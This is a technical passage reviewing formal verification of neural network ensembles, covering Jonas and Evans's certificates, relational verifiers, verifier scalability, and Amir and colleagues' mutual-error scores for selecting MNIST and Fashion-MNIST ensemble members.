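Jonas and Evans (2020) applied neural network verification to ensembles in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, using one complete method and one incomplete one. Amir and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first attempt to do this, but it was not. Unlike Jonas and Evans, they scored pairs of networks by their mutual errors and used the scores to replace ensemble members.

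Jonas and Evans considered three ways to combine members: averaging their scores, unanimity, and majority. Under unanimity, the ensemble gives a label only if all members choose it, and under majority, only if more than half do. Otherwise it rejects the input. For these two rules, they call an ensemble robust around an image if no point in the ball makes it give a wrong label. An attack that only causes a rejection does not count, so these certificates are a weaker guarantee than robust accuracy.

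The paper proves that if the averaging ensemble is robust in a ball, so is the unanimity ensemble. At any point in the ball, the members' scores for the correct label add up to more than their scores for any wrong label u. At least one member must then score the correct label above u, so the members can't all choose u.

The converse fails, because an ensemble can be wrong on an input where its members share no error. Networks A and B from the hand-worked case are never wrong together, but at x₁ = −1 their margins are −0.5 and 0.5, so the mean margin is zero, which counts as an error.

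The theorem also doesn't rule out mutual errors. As in the example for ADP, the average can be right even when every member is wrong, if the members favour different wrong labels. A certificate for the average of two members proves that they have no mutual error only when there are just two labels.

For the complete method, Jonas and Evans used mixed integer programming on two shallow MNIST networks, one trained to be robust on even digits and the other on odd digits. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the smallest change, measured by the sum of all pixel changes, that fools each network separately and the smallest that fools their average. At every distance, they could certify the average on more images than either network alone. But the method scaled badly to deeper and convolutional networks.

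They therefore turned to an incomplete method, the convex adversarial polytope, which uses a simpler convex region to enclose all outputs reachable from the ball. The members were now MNIST networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The method handles linear layers, so it can treat the averaging ensemble as one network. Training made each member robust only for its share of the digits. The table gives the best-certified ensemble of each size at ε = 0.1.

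| Members | Certified, averaging | Certified, unanimity | Unaltered images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, trained on all digits | 72.7% | 72.7% | none |
| Two, five digits each | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| Five, two digits each | 85.3% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| Ten, one digit each | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

Most of the gain seems to come from specialisation. To certify unanimity, Jonas and Evans needed only one member that was robust by itself. In the five-member ensemble, the network responsible for "0" and "5" was certified on 88.0% of those digits but only 16.7% of all test images. Five such specialists would together cover about 83.5% of the images, close to the 84.1% certified under unanimity. Verifying the average raised the figure by only 1.2 percentage points.

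Specialisation also explains the poor result for majority voting. With five members, Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images, because their check required three members to be individually robust and each image usually had only one specialist. The vote may still withstand attack on those images, because different members could form the correct majority at different points, and separate checks can't detect that.

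### Verifiers that track several runs together

Relational verifiers check properties that link several runs of a network. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents one called RACoon. It is mainly applied to universal adversarial perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. Two images may each have a successful perturbation without having one in common, just as two networks may each have weaknesses without sharing an error.

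RACoon starts from a linear lower bound on the margin in each run. For images x₁ and x₂ and a shared perturbation δ, write these bounds as L₁·(x₁ + δ) + b₁ and L₂·(x₂ + δ) + b₂. It then solves a linear program:

minimise t, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, L₁·(x₁ + δ) + b₁ ≤ t and L₂·(x₂ + δ) + b₂ ≤ t.

The smallest possible t is the lowest value the larger of the two bounds can take. If this value is positive, at least one image keeps its correct label under every permitted perturbation.

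The same program can check two networks for a mutual error by taking one bound from each and setting both images to x₀. For example, suppose the constant in the margins of networks A and B is 0.6 instead of 0.5. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(−x₁) is at most (1 − x₁)/2, so A's margin is at least 0.1 + x₁/2. B's is at least 0.1 − x₁/2. Each bound alone can fall to −0.4, but their mean is 0.1 everywhere, so at least one of them is always positive. The linear program therefore proves that A and B have no mutual error without splitting any nodes.

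RACoon's main advance is how it chooses the bounds. If a ReLU node's input z can be positive or negative, αz is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Earlier verifiers chose the slopes for each run separately, whereas RACoon optimises them together by applying gradient methods to the dual of the linear program, which assigns a weight to each run.

An example with two networks shows why this matters. Let a single input x range from −1 to 3, and let the margins be

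- F: ReLU(x) − 0.5x − 0.1
- G: 0.5x + 0.2

F is wrong for x between −0.2 and 0.2, and G is wrong for x ≤ −0.4, so they have no mutual error. Slope α = 0.5 gives F the best worst-case bound, which is −0.1 everywhere. The proof then fails, because neither bound is positive where G is wrong. With α = 0, F's bound is −0.5x − 0.1. This is much worse at x = 3, where it is −1.6, but it is positive for every x below −0.2. G's margin is positive for every x above −0.4, so at least one of the two is positive at every x in the range.

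RACoon remains incomplete because Banerjee and Singh left adding branch and bound to future work. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later tool, RABBit, that uses branch and bound for universal perturbations and splits the nodes of individual runs. The paper's own tool, SABRE, checks global robustness, which requires a network's outputs to be close whenever two inputs in a given region are close. It tracks the difference between each node's values in the two runs and splits cases by whether that difference is positive or negative. On a set of 817 problems, SABRE solved more problems than methods that split individual nodes, and solved them faster, but it is still incomplete.

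SABRE's approach is harder to transfer to ensemble members. In two runs of one network, a layer with weights W turns a difference y − y′ into W(y − y′), so small differences stay easy to follow. For two networks with weights W₁ and W₂, the corresponding difference is

W₁y − W₂y′ = W₁(y − y′) + (W₁ − W₂)y′.

The last term appears even when both networks receive the same input, and it need not be small. Networks trained from different random weights also have no natural pairing of nodes, because node 7 in one network may behave quite differently from node 7 in the other. Tracking differences is more promising for near-copies of a network than for separately trained members.

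A relational verifier for mutual errors would thus need to accept different weights in each run, use the same input x for both, and bound the two margins without matching nodes. With ten labels, it would have to cover all 81 pairs of wrong labels, for example by solving one linear program per pair.

Some verifiers already handle different networks given the same input. Banerjee and Singh cite work by Paulsen and colleagues (2020, 2021) on checking local equivalence, meaning whether the networks' outputs agree within a region. This differs from checking whether they share errors, because two networks can disagree and both be wrong.

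### How large the networks can be

The 2022 timeout figures come from one verifier, and tools have improved since. The 2026 verification competition indicates the network sizes that verifiers now attempt. For comparison, each MNIST network in the experiments by Amir and colleagues has about 24,000 parameters. The time limits below are averages.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Queries | Time limit per query |
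|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Fully connected networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 30 seconds |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 2.5–3.8 million | 400 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%, in the competition's main track. This rate also covers much smaller networks, such as aircraft controllers with five inputs. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, while the transformers are hard to verify despite their small size.

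A more relevant test used six convolutional networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. On 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%. At ε = 8/255, both versions timed out on about 1.3%. A pair query on two members with the same design also doubles the network's width, but these results do not show how much harder such a query would be for members of this size.

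Verifiers continue to get faster. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, and its developers stated that a new technique could cut running time by more than half on certain control problems (quoted in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits several nodes at once, which reduced average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems. Such gains help with pair queries near the time limit, but they are small compared with the exponential growth in node states as an ensemble adds members.

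Pair queries have also become easier to write. The older version of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, could describe only one network at a time, so a user had to merge two networks first, as Amir and colleagues did. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, allows several networks in one query. The verifier PyRAT uses this feature to track relations between networks as well as between inputs.

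Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. They list independently checkable proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term goal for the competition.

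## Selecting ensemble members by their shared errors

Pair queries can guide the choice of an ensemble's members. Amir and colleagues train more networks than the ensemble needs, use a verifier to count the mutual errors of each pair, and replace members that share many errors with the rest. Training extra networks and discarding some, known as ensemble pruning, is common, but using a verifier's error counts to decide which to discard is new.

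### Scores for pairs and for members

The method tests networks only around agreement points, which are inputs that all the networks label the same way. Amir and colleagues also require that label to be correct, so any error the verifier finds in the surrounding perturbation ball is due to the perturbation. Agreement points tend to be easy images, so a single network should rarely err near them, and two networks should err together even more rarely. Amir and colleagues take such joint errors as a sign that the two networks tend to fail together.

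This choice excludes every image that at least one network misclassifies before any perturbation. The scores therefore leave out errors the networks share on unperturbed images, and they do not directly measure robustness on harder images, where an attacker is most likely to succeed.

For two members a and b, m agreement points and a perturbation size ε, the mutual error score is

ME(a, b) = (number of the m balls in which a and b have a mutual error) / m.

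The uniqueness score of a member in an ensemble of k networks is one minus its average mutual error score with the others:

US(a) = 1 − [sum of ME(a, b) over the other members b] / (k − 1).

A uniqueness score of 100% means that the verifier found no error that the member shares with any other member. A score of 0% means that it found a shared error with every other member in every ball. The score depends on which other members are in the ensemble, so replacing one member can change the scores of all the others.

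For example, the network N2 in the MNIST experiments belongs to an ensemble of five, so it forms four pairs. With 200 agreement points per pair, that makes 800 queries for each value of ε. At ε = 0.02 the verifier returned SAT for 93 of them, so N2's uniqueness score is 1 − 93/800 = 88.38%. If the network N9 replaces N2, it scores 97.88% with the same four partners, which corresponds to 17 SAT results.

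The formula counts only SAT results as errors, so a timeout has the same effect as a proof that no mutual error exists. At ε = 0.02 this doesn't affect N2's score, because all its queries finished. At ε = 0.05, N2 had 646 SAT results, 127 UNSAT results and 27 timeouts. Its score is 19.3%, but it would be 15.9% if a mutual error existed for every query that timed out. For N4, another member of the same ensemble, the figures are 24.9% and 18.5%. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the results don't strictly prove that N4 is the more unique of the two at this perturbation size.

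### The greedy swap

The selection procedure improves an ensemble one member at a time:

1. Train n networks independently, and find m correctly labeled agreement points for all of them in data that the training did not use.
2. Choose any k of the networks as the starting ensemble.
3. Run the pair queries and compute each member's uniqueness score.
4. Pick a member with a low score.
5. For every network outside the ensemble, compute the score it would have in that member's place. If the best of these scores is higher than the outgoing member's score, make the swap.
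6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no candidate scores higher, or until a limit on time or on the number of rounds.

The swaps must end. A swap affects only the pairs that include the outgoing or the incoming network. If the incoming network has a higher score, its pairs have fewer mutual errors than the outgoing network's pairs had, so the total over all pairs in the ensemble falls. This total is a whole number and can't go below zero. For example, the ensemble N1 to N5 has 198 mutual errors at ε = 0.02, out of a possible 2,000 (ten pairs in 200 balls). Replacing N2 with N9 removes 93 and adds 17, which leaves 122. Since the total falls with every swap, no ensemble can recur, and a pool of ten networks has only 252 possible ensembles of five.

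The argument assumes that every round uses the same score. N9 is the best replacement for N2 at ε = 0.02 and 0.03, but N10 is best at 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. Changing ε between rounds could therefore undo earlier swaps and make the search return repeatedly to the same ensembles. The argument also concerns the number of mutual errors between pairs, not the robust accuracy of the whole ensemble.

The procedure may also stop before it reaches the best composition. Suppose an ensemble needs two members from a pool of four networks, A, B, C and D. A and B have mutual errors in 10% of balls, C and D have none, and every other pair has them in 20%. If the search starts with A and B, any single swap raises the rate to 20%, so it stops there without finding C and D.

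With a pool of ten, there is little reason to accept this risk. At one value of ε, the first round takes 6,000 queries (2,000 for the pairs in the ensemble and 4,000 for the five candidates), while all 45 pairs take only 9,000. Amir and colleagues eventually ran the queries for all 45 pairs in each pool to compare verification with attacks. These results are enough to add up the mutual errors of all 252 compositions without further queries.

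The greedy search becomes useful in larger pools. To choose five members from 100 networks with 200 agreement points, scoring every pair would take 990,000 queries for each value of ε. The first round of the greedy search takes 78,000 queries, and each later round adds about 19,000, because the search only has to score pairs between the newest member and the remaining candidates.

### Swaps on MNIST

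Amir and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 30 nodes. The networks differ only because of randomness in training. N1 to N5 formed one ensemble, with 97.8% accuracy on unaltered images, and N6 to N10 formed another, with 97.3%. All 200 agreement points were images of "0", the digit that the networks classify most accurately. For each ensemble, the researchers queried every pair of networks at each point with six perturbation sizes, from 0.01 to 0.06 in steps of 0.01, for a total of 12,000 queries.

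| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Uniqueness score, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 96.42% | 90.75% |
| N2 | 96.55% | 88.38% |
| N3 | 96.40% | 90.63% |
| N4 | 96.46% | 92.13% |
| N5 | 96.29% | 88.63% |
| N6 | 96.44% | 97.38% |
| N7 | 96.48% | 96.75% |
| N8 | 96.57% | 97.50% |
| N9 | 96.51% | 98.88% |
| N10 | 96.46% | 97.75% |

Accuracy on unaltered images would have been a poor basis for selecting members here, because N2 is the most accurate member of its ensemble but has the lowest uniqueness score.

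Amir and colleagues tried replacing N2 with N9 in the first ensemble and, separately, replacing N5 with N9. They used the verifier to measure each whole ensemble's robust accuracy around 200 random test images, which could show any digit and did not have to be agreement points. Both new ensembles were more robust than the original, including on digits other than "0", and they almost always remained robust around the images where the original had been. The comparison covers ε from 0.02 to 0.05, because nearly every ball was safe at 0.01 and almost none was at 0.06.

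They also ran the experiment in reverse. N9 and N10 had the highest scores in the second ensemble, and replacing either with N4 lowered the ensemble's robust accuracy. Tables in the extended version of the paper by Amir and colleagues show that, in N10's place, N4 scored higher than any other network from the first ensemble at four of the six perturbation sizes. A lower-scoring replacement might have reduced accuracy more.

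The swaps apparently had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images, but the paper's figures conflict. According to the main text, all the new ensembles were within 0.2 percentage points of the originals, which had accuracies of 97.8% and 97.3%. An appendix gives a range of 97.7% to 98.7% for the four new ensembles. The two statements can't both be right, since an ensemble within 0.2 points of 97.3% has at most 97.5%, which is below that range. The appendix also mentions a slight tendency for accuracy to fall as robust accuracy rises.

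Amir and colleagues also gave two different sources for the agreement points, validation data in the paper and the test set in their conference slides. If the points came from the test set, some could also be among the 200 images used to measure robust accuracy. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the expected overlap is about four, too few to matter much.

The timeouts are a more serious limitation. More than a third of the whole-ensemble queries on MNIST timed out, so some of the difference between two ensembles could be due to which queries the verifier finished.

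The improving and worsening swaps are also less independent than they look, because one group of networks shares far fewer errors than the other. Over all six perturbation sizes, the verifier found mutual errors in 44.7% of queries on pairs within N1 to N5, 22.6% within N6 to N10, and 29.2% on mixed pairs. Both improving swaps moved a network from the N6 to N10 group into the N1 to N5 group, and both worsening swaps did the opposite.

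Any of the five networks N6 to N10 would have scored higher than N2 in its place at every perturbation size, so replacing N2 with a random one of them would also have counted as an improving swap. The experiments support the claim that large differences in uniqueness go with differences in robust accuracy, but they do not test whether the highest-scoring candidate makes a better member than an average one.

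### Swaps on Fashion-MNIST

Amir and colleagues repeated the study with ten networks of the same design, N11 to N20, trained on Fashion-MNIST. Individual accuracy was between 87.05% and 87.53%, and the two starting ensembles reached 88.22% and 88.48%. All the agreement points were images labeled "Coat". Mutual errors occurred in 61% of all pair queries, compared with 31% on MNIST.

The two groups were much more alike this time, with mutual errors in 60.4% of queries within N11 to N15 and 62.4% within N16 to N20. This is a better test of the method because the result depends less on which group the replacement comes from. Amir and colleagues worked on N16 to N20, whose scores varied more.

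Amir and colleagues first replaced N20, the member with the lowest score at ε = 0.02, with N15. They then recomputed the scores and replaced N16 with N12. Robust accuracy rose after each swap, except that at ε = 0.04 the ensemble with N15 had a lower measured robust accuracy than the original, which they attribute to timeouts. This suggests that they count an unsettled ball as not robust when they test a whole ensemble, although a timeout on a pair query counts in the pair's favour.

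When they made swaps in the reverse direction, replacing N18 with N13 and then N17 with N11, robust accuracy fell. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the original throughout.

The next table shows one swap of each kind on the two datasets, with the removed member's score in the original ensemble and its replacement's score in the new one.

| Starting ensemble | Swap | Outgoing member's score, ε = 0.02 | Newcomer's score, ε = 0.02 | Robust accuracy of the ensemble |
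|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 to N5 | N2 for N9 | 88.4% | 97.9% | Rose |
| N6 to N10 | N10 for N4 | 97.8% | 95.8% | Fell |
| N16 to N20 | N20 for N15 | 66.8% | 76.3% | Rose, except at ε = 0.04 |
| N16 to N20 | N18 for N13 | 80.1% | 66.5% | Fell |

Amir and colleagues built eight modified ensembles on the two datasets, and apart from that exception, all eight changed in the predicted direction. The eight results overlap because N9 and N4 each appear in two of the MNIST swaps, and the second Fashion-MNIST swaps build on the first.

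In the appendix, Amir and colleagues report that Fashion-MNIST ensembles chosen on coats were also more robust on other images of coats, including ones that were not agreement points. But unlike with the digits, robust accuracy on one kind of clothing did not imply robust accuracy on another. They find this unsurprising because the dataset is harder, and two networks that rarely err together on coats may still err together on dresses.

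They recommend choosing agreement points whose labels are distributed as in the training data, but do not report testing this. This would also require more queries to keep the same precision on each label. If 200 agreement points cover ten labels equally, each label has 20 points, and a single mutual error changes a pair's score on that label by five percentage points.

### Whether gradient attacks would choose the same members

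Amir and colleagues also used attacks to search for mutual errors, because attacks scale to much larger networks than verification does. They built three attacks on pairs of networks, based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step gradient attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, and on its iterative form, I-FGSM.

Attacking the average of the two networks would not be enough, because the attack could succeed by fooling one network by a wide margin while the other stays right. Amir and colleagues instead minimise

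ELU(margin of network 1) + ELU(margin of network 2),

where ELU(z) equals z when z is zero or positive and eᶻ − 1 when z is negative. Suppose the margins are 2 and −3, so only the second network is wrong. Their sum is −1, as if the attack had already succeeded. The ELU terms are 2 and about −0.95, so their sum is still positive. At this point, the function falls about 20 times faster when the first margin falls than when the second one does, so the attack concentrates on the network it has not yet fooled.

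Their first two attacks, one based on FGSM and the other on I-FGSM, push each network towards the label it ranks second on the unaltered image. The last uses I-FGSM and pushes each network towards whichever wrong label currently has the highest score. The comparison covers all 45 pairs in each pool, 200 agreement points and six perturbation sizes, or 108,000 searches in total.

| Method | Mutual errors, MNIST | Mutual errors, Fashion-MNIST | Total | Average uniqueness, N1 to N5 | Average uniqueness, N6 to N10 |
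|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, fixed target | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| I-FGSM, fixed target | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| I-FGSM, any wrong label | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 | 83.1% | 92.5% |
| Verification | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 | 55% | 77% |

The best attack found about 45% fewer mutual errors than the verifier, and on MNIST it found a third as many. A stronger attack could narrow this gap but could not show that the verifier had overcounted, because every SAT result comes with an actual image.

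Amir and colleagues argue that the attacks make the two MNIST ensembles look fairly similar, while verification reveals a large difference. The gap does grow in percentage points, from 9 with the best attack to 22 with verification. But the attacks separate the ensembles just as well in relative terms. They find 2.1 to 2.3 times as many mutual errors in the first ensemble as in the second, and verification finds 2.0 times as many.

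For selection, the order of the members matters more than the size of the scores. The appendix shows that all three attacks rank N2 last among N1 to N5 at every perturbation size from 0.02 to 0.06, as verification does. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.02, the best attack ranks N16 to N20 in the same order as verification, with N18 first and N20 last. Selecting by the best attack's scores would have removed the same members in both cases. It is less clear whether it would also have led to the same replacements, because the appendix does not list attack scores for the candidates.

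The best attack missed one difference that verification detected. The average uniqueness of the two starting ensembles on Fashion-MNIST differs by about 2 percentage points according to the verifier and by 0.01 according to the best attack. I-FGSM with a fixed target found fewer mutual errors overall, but it measured a gap of 1.1 points in the same direction as the verifier.

The comparison may also understate what attacks can do, because the description of the attacks gives neither the number of steps nor the number of starting points. Both matter a good deal. In the tests of diversity training, 50 gradient steps broke ensembles that had withstood a single step.

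The rule for counting successes may also have disadvantaged the attacks. The published results count an attack as successful only if each network's original runner-up label ends up with the highest score. The verification queries, as the paper describes them, require only that the runner-up score higher than the correct label, and the definition of a mutual error accepts any wrong label. The attack that can aim for any wrong label probably found some mutual errors that Amir and colleagues left out of the total. The published data also record successes under the looser conditions, so the successes can be recounted.

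A stronger attack would make the verifier less necessary for this task. The uniqueness score depends only on the number of SAT results, so an UNSAT result and a timeout affect it equally. An attack that found nearly all the mutual errors would therefore produce nearly the same scores as the verifier. The verifier's proofs would still help confirm that the attack had missed little.

On networks this small, running time is not a strong reason to prefer either approach. An attack typically took a few seconds, about as long as most pair queries, but the queries that timed out took much longer. In the first MNIST ensemble, 304 of the 12,000 pair queries ran for the full two hours, or about 600 hours in total.

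### Shared weaknesses or fragile members

Two networks can have few mutual errors because they fail at different points, or because they seldom fail at all. The mutual error score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose an attacker can fool networks A and B separately in 60% of balls each, and networks C and D in 10% each:

| Pair | Balls in which each network has a weakness | Balls with a mutual error | Share of each network's weak balls that contain a mutual error |
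|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C and D | 10% | 9% | 90% |

The selection method prefers C and D to A and B because their mutual error score is lower, at 9% compared with 30%. But C and D are the pair that nearly always fails together. In nine out of ten balls where an attacker can fool C, some point fools both models.

Making C and D more similar couldn't raise their score much further. Two networks can't have mutual errors in more balls than the sturdier one has weaknesses in, so even two exact copies of C would score only 10%. Selecting for high uniqueness could therefore fill an ensemble with near-copies of one sturdy network.

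Preferring C and D is still reasonable, because an ensemble's owner wants few joint failures, whatever their cause, and A and B fail together more than three times as often. But if uniqueness mostly reflects how hard each network is to fool, the successful swaps show that more robust members make a more robust ensemble, which is less surprising and can be exploited without pair queries. The results on diversity training make this explanation plausible, because much of the robustness of those ensembles came from their individual members.

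Dividing a pair's mutual error score by the weakness rate of its sturdier member would isolate the tendency to fail together. This ratio is 50% for A and B and 90% for C and D. Selecting on it alone would be worse than selecting on uniqueness, because it would favour A and B. An owner would need to know both how often each member fails and how often the failures coincide.

The tables by Amir and colleagues contain some indirect evidence. They give the uniqueness score of each MNIST network with four partners from its own ensemble and with four partners from the other one. For N1 to N5, the outside partners are N6 to N9, and for N6 to N10 they are N1, N3, N4 and N5. These are the scores at ε = 0.05:

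| Network | With partners from its own ensemble | With partners from the other ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 22.4% | 45.0% |
| N2 | 19.3% | 41.3% |
| N3 | 21.9% | 43.1% |
| N4 | 24.9% | 46.8% |
| N5 | 22.1% | 44.0% |
| N6 | 57.9% | 44.5% |
| N7 | 56.9% | 44.5% |
| N8 | 56.3% | 42.0% |
| N9 | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| N10 | 63.1% | 55.3% |

Within each ensemble, the networks rank in the same order with either set of partners, except that N6 and N7 tie in the last column. Among N1 to N5, N4 ranks first and N2 last. Counting every timeout as an error does not change the networks' order with their own partners. The two orders agree less closely at smaller perturbation sizes, but N9 and N10 are the two best-scoring candidates in their ensemble at every size from 0.02 upwards.

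A network's score thus seems to depend mainly on the network itself and much less on how well it matches particular partners. If certain combinations were especially good or bad, the networks' order would change with their partners.

N6 to N10 all share fewer errors with one another than with N1 to N5, the networks of the first ensemble. If each group had its own characteristic weakness, we would expect the opposite. The simplest explanation is that N1 to N5 are easier to fool, and so share more errors with every other network.

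This evidence is not conclusive, because a network can also score well with every partner if its weaknesses are unusual. An attacker may be able to fool N10 as often as it fools N2, but only at points where the other networks are right. The pair queries would return UNSAT both in that case and if N10 were hard to fool.

Amir and colleagues published their code, trained networks and results in May 2022. The published verification results cover pairs and whole ensembles but not single networks. They give a lower limit on each network's fragility, since a ball with a mutual error contains a weakness of both networks, but no upper limit, because a network may also have weaknesses that none of the others shares. We therefore can't tell from these results alone whether N10 has few weaknesses or has weaknesses that the other networks rarely share.

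New queries could be run on the trained networks individually. Checking ten networks around 200 agreement points at six perturbation sizes would take 12,000 single-network queries for each dataset, compared with 54,000 pair queries. Each single-network query would involve half as many ReLU nodes as a pair query.

With these results, one could build an ensemble from the five individually most robust networks and compare its robust accuracy with that of an ensemble chosen by uniqueness. If the two did equally well, the pair queries would add computation without any benefit. A more informative experiment would use a larger pool and compare networks that are equally easy to fool but differ in how many errors they share with others. Any advantage of the networks with higher uniqueness scores would then be due to where they fail. Amir and colleagues did not compare their method with selection by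 individual robustness or with random swaps.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent replication of the selection results appears to have been published. The paper by Amir and colleagues has 14 Scopus citations, according to the Hebrew University's research portal, so the method has attracted limited attention.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), which shares authors with the 2022 study, and *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) apply verification to a different problem, judging how networks will behave on inputs unlike their training data. Both select networks by how much the networks disagree rather than by their mutual errors, so neither tests the uniqueness score.

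In 2022, Amir and colleagues planned to extend their method to networks that predict numbers and to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions from rewards. They also wanted to combine verification with gradient attacks and to use faster, incomplete verifiers on larger networks. Attacks would give an upper limit on uniqueness by finding some of a pair's mutual errors, and incomplete verifiers would give a lower limit by proving that some balls contain none. If a candidate's lower limit is above the upper limit of the member it would replace, the swap is justified without settling the remaining queries.

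## From pairs of members to the whole ensemble

The selection method scores pairs of networks, but an ensemble of five makes a single decision. Whether pair results prove anything about that decision depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs.

### What pair queries prove about a majority vote

A majority vote of five members can fail at a point x only if at least three of them are wrong at x. Any three such members form three pairs, and both members of each pair are wrong at x, so all three pairs have a mutual error in any perturbation ball that contains x.

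Three members form a suspect trio in a ball if every pair among them has a mutual error there. If a ball contains no suspect trio, the majority vote is right at every point in it. A ball where only one or two pairs have mutual errors can't contain a suspect trio. Six of the ten pairs can have mutual errors without forming one, for example if N1 and N2 each share errors with N3, N4 and N5, and no other pair does. If seven pairs have mutual errors, the ball always contains a suspect trio.

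The proof has two conditions:

- Every query must use the full output condition, not the runner-up shortcut.
- A timeout must count as a possible mutual error, unlike in the uniqueness score.

Amir and colleagues used the shortcut, so their results prove nothing about a majority vote. If the full condition gave the same results, their totals would set a lower bound on how often the vote is robust. At ε = 0.02, the ten pairs in N1 to N5 had 198 mutual errors and one timeout across 200 balls. Each ball with a suspect trio accounts for at least three of these 199 possible errors, so at most 66 balls can contain one. The vote would then be robust in at least 134 balls, or 67%. The next table gives the same calculation for both MNIST ensembles.

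| ε | Possible mutual errors, N1 to N5 | Balls where the vote must be robust | Possible mutual errors, N6 to N10 | Balls where the vote must be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | at least 196 of 200 | 1 | all 200 |
| 0.02 | 199 | at least 134 | 47 | at least 185 |
| 0.03 | 690 | no guarantee | 183 | at least 139 |
| 0.04 | 1,288 | no guarantee | 465 | at least 45 |
| 0.05 | 1,657 | no guarantee | 853 | no guarantee |

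The totals don't show how the errors are distributed, so checking each ball for suspect trios could only raise these figures. The figures don't cover harder images, because every ball surrounds an agreement point.

The greedy swap lowers the total number of mutual errors, on which this guarantee depends. Replacing N2 with N9 at ε = 0.02 would raise the guarantee from 134 balls to 159, provided none of N9's queries timed out. But a lower total doesn't always mean fewer suspect trios. Suppose the outgoing member shares one error with N1 in each of four balls, and none of these errors belongs to a suspect trio. Its replacement might share one error with N1 and one with N3, both in a single ball where N1 and N3 already share an error. The swap then removes four mutual errors and adds two, but creates a suspect trio.

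### Why a suspect trio does not prove a failure

The three pairs in a trio can each share an error at a different point. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount d between −1 and 1. Member A is wrong at d = −0.8 and d = 0.8, member B at −0.8 and 0.4, and member C at 0.4 and 0.8. Each pair shares an error, so A, B and C are a suspect trio. But no value of d makes all three wrong, so if the other two members are always right, the correct label wins by at least three votes to two.

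Even if three members are wrong at the same point, the vote can still be right if their wrong labels differ.

A query on three networks at once can determine whether they all err at the same point. Amir and colleagues note that their definitions extend to larger subsets, which gives a more precise measure but takes more computation. Three of the MNIST networks have about 10²⁷ combinations of node states, a billion times as many as two. An owner could run the pair queries first and then query only the suspect trios. If every trio query is UNSAT, the vote is robust. If one is SAT, running all five members on the image the verifier found shows whether the vote fails there. Even if the vote is correct on that image, it could still fail elsewhere in the ball.

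### When a majority of members are individually robust

Single-network queries are smaller still, and they can sometimes prove that a vote is robust. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the condition as a theorem. For an odd number k of models and a label c, if at least (k + 1)/2 of the models output c at every point in the ball, so does the majority vote. This holds because c always has more than half of the votes, whatever the other models output.

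The common label is essential. Suppose two of five members always answer "0", a third always answers "6", and the other two answer "0" on the unaltered image. These three never change their answer, but an attacker who makes the other two answer "6" turns a vote of four to one for "0" into three to two for "6".

When c is the correct label, the pair argument proves everything this theorem does for five members. If three members are right throughout the ball, only the other two can share an error, so no suspect trio exists. The pair argument also covers balls where an attacker can fool each of the five members separately, but never two of them at the same point. The theorem can't prove the vote robust there, because no member is individually robust. The majority certificates of Jonas and Evans have the same limitation.

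Maloyan also separates accuracy from robustness. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if every member is right with the same probability above 0.5 and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the number of members grows. The same argument applies to robustness only if each member is right throughout the ball with probability above 0.5 and these events are independent across members. For example, if five members are each right throughout 60% of balls, independently of one another, then in about 68% of balls at least three members are right throughout.

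Hard images can make these events dependent, but an attacker can't, because the events already allow for the attacker's best choice of point. Without independence, the share of balls in which at least three of the five members are robust could be anything from 33% to 100%. It is 33% if all five are robust in a third of the balls and exactly two are robust in each of the others.

### Why averaging breaks the argument

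A majority vote gives each member one vote, however wrong it is. An average has no such limit. Take two members, two labels and a ball of radius 1 around zero, with these margins:

- Member 1: 0.5 + 3x₁
- Member 2: 0.5 − x₁

Member 1 is wrong when x₁ is at most −1/6, and member 2 is wrong when x₁ is at least 0.5, so they have no mutual error. Their average margin is 0.5 + x₁. At x₁ = −1 it is −0.5, so the average is wrong even though member 2 is correct by a margin of 1.5.

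The same can happen with five members. Suppose four have a constant margin of 0.5, and the fifth has a margin of 0.5 + 10x₁. Only the fifth is ever wrong, so every member has a uniqueness score of 100% and a majority vote is robust. But the average margin is 0.5 + 2x₁, which falls to −1.5 at x₁ = −1.

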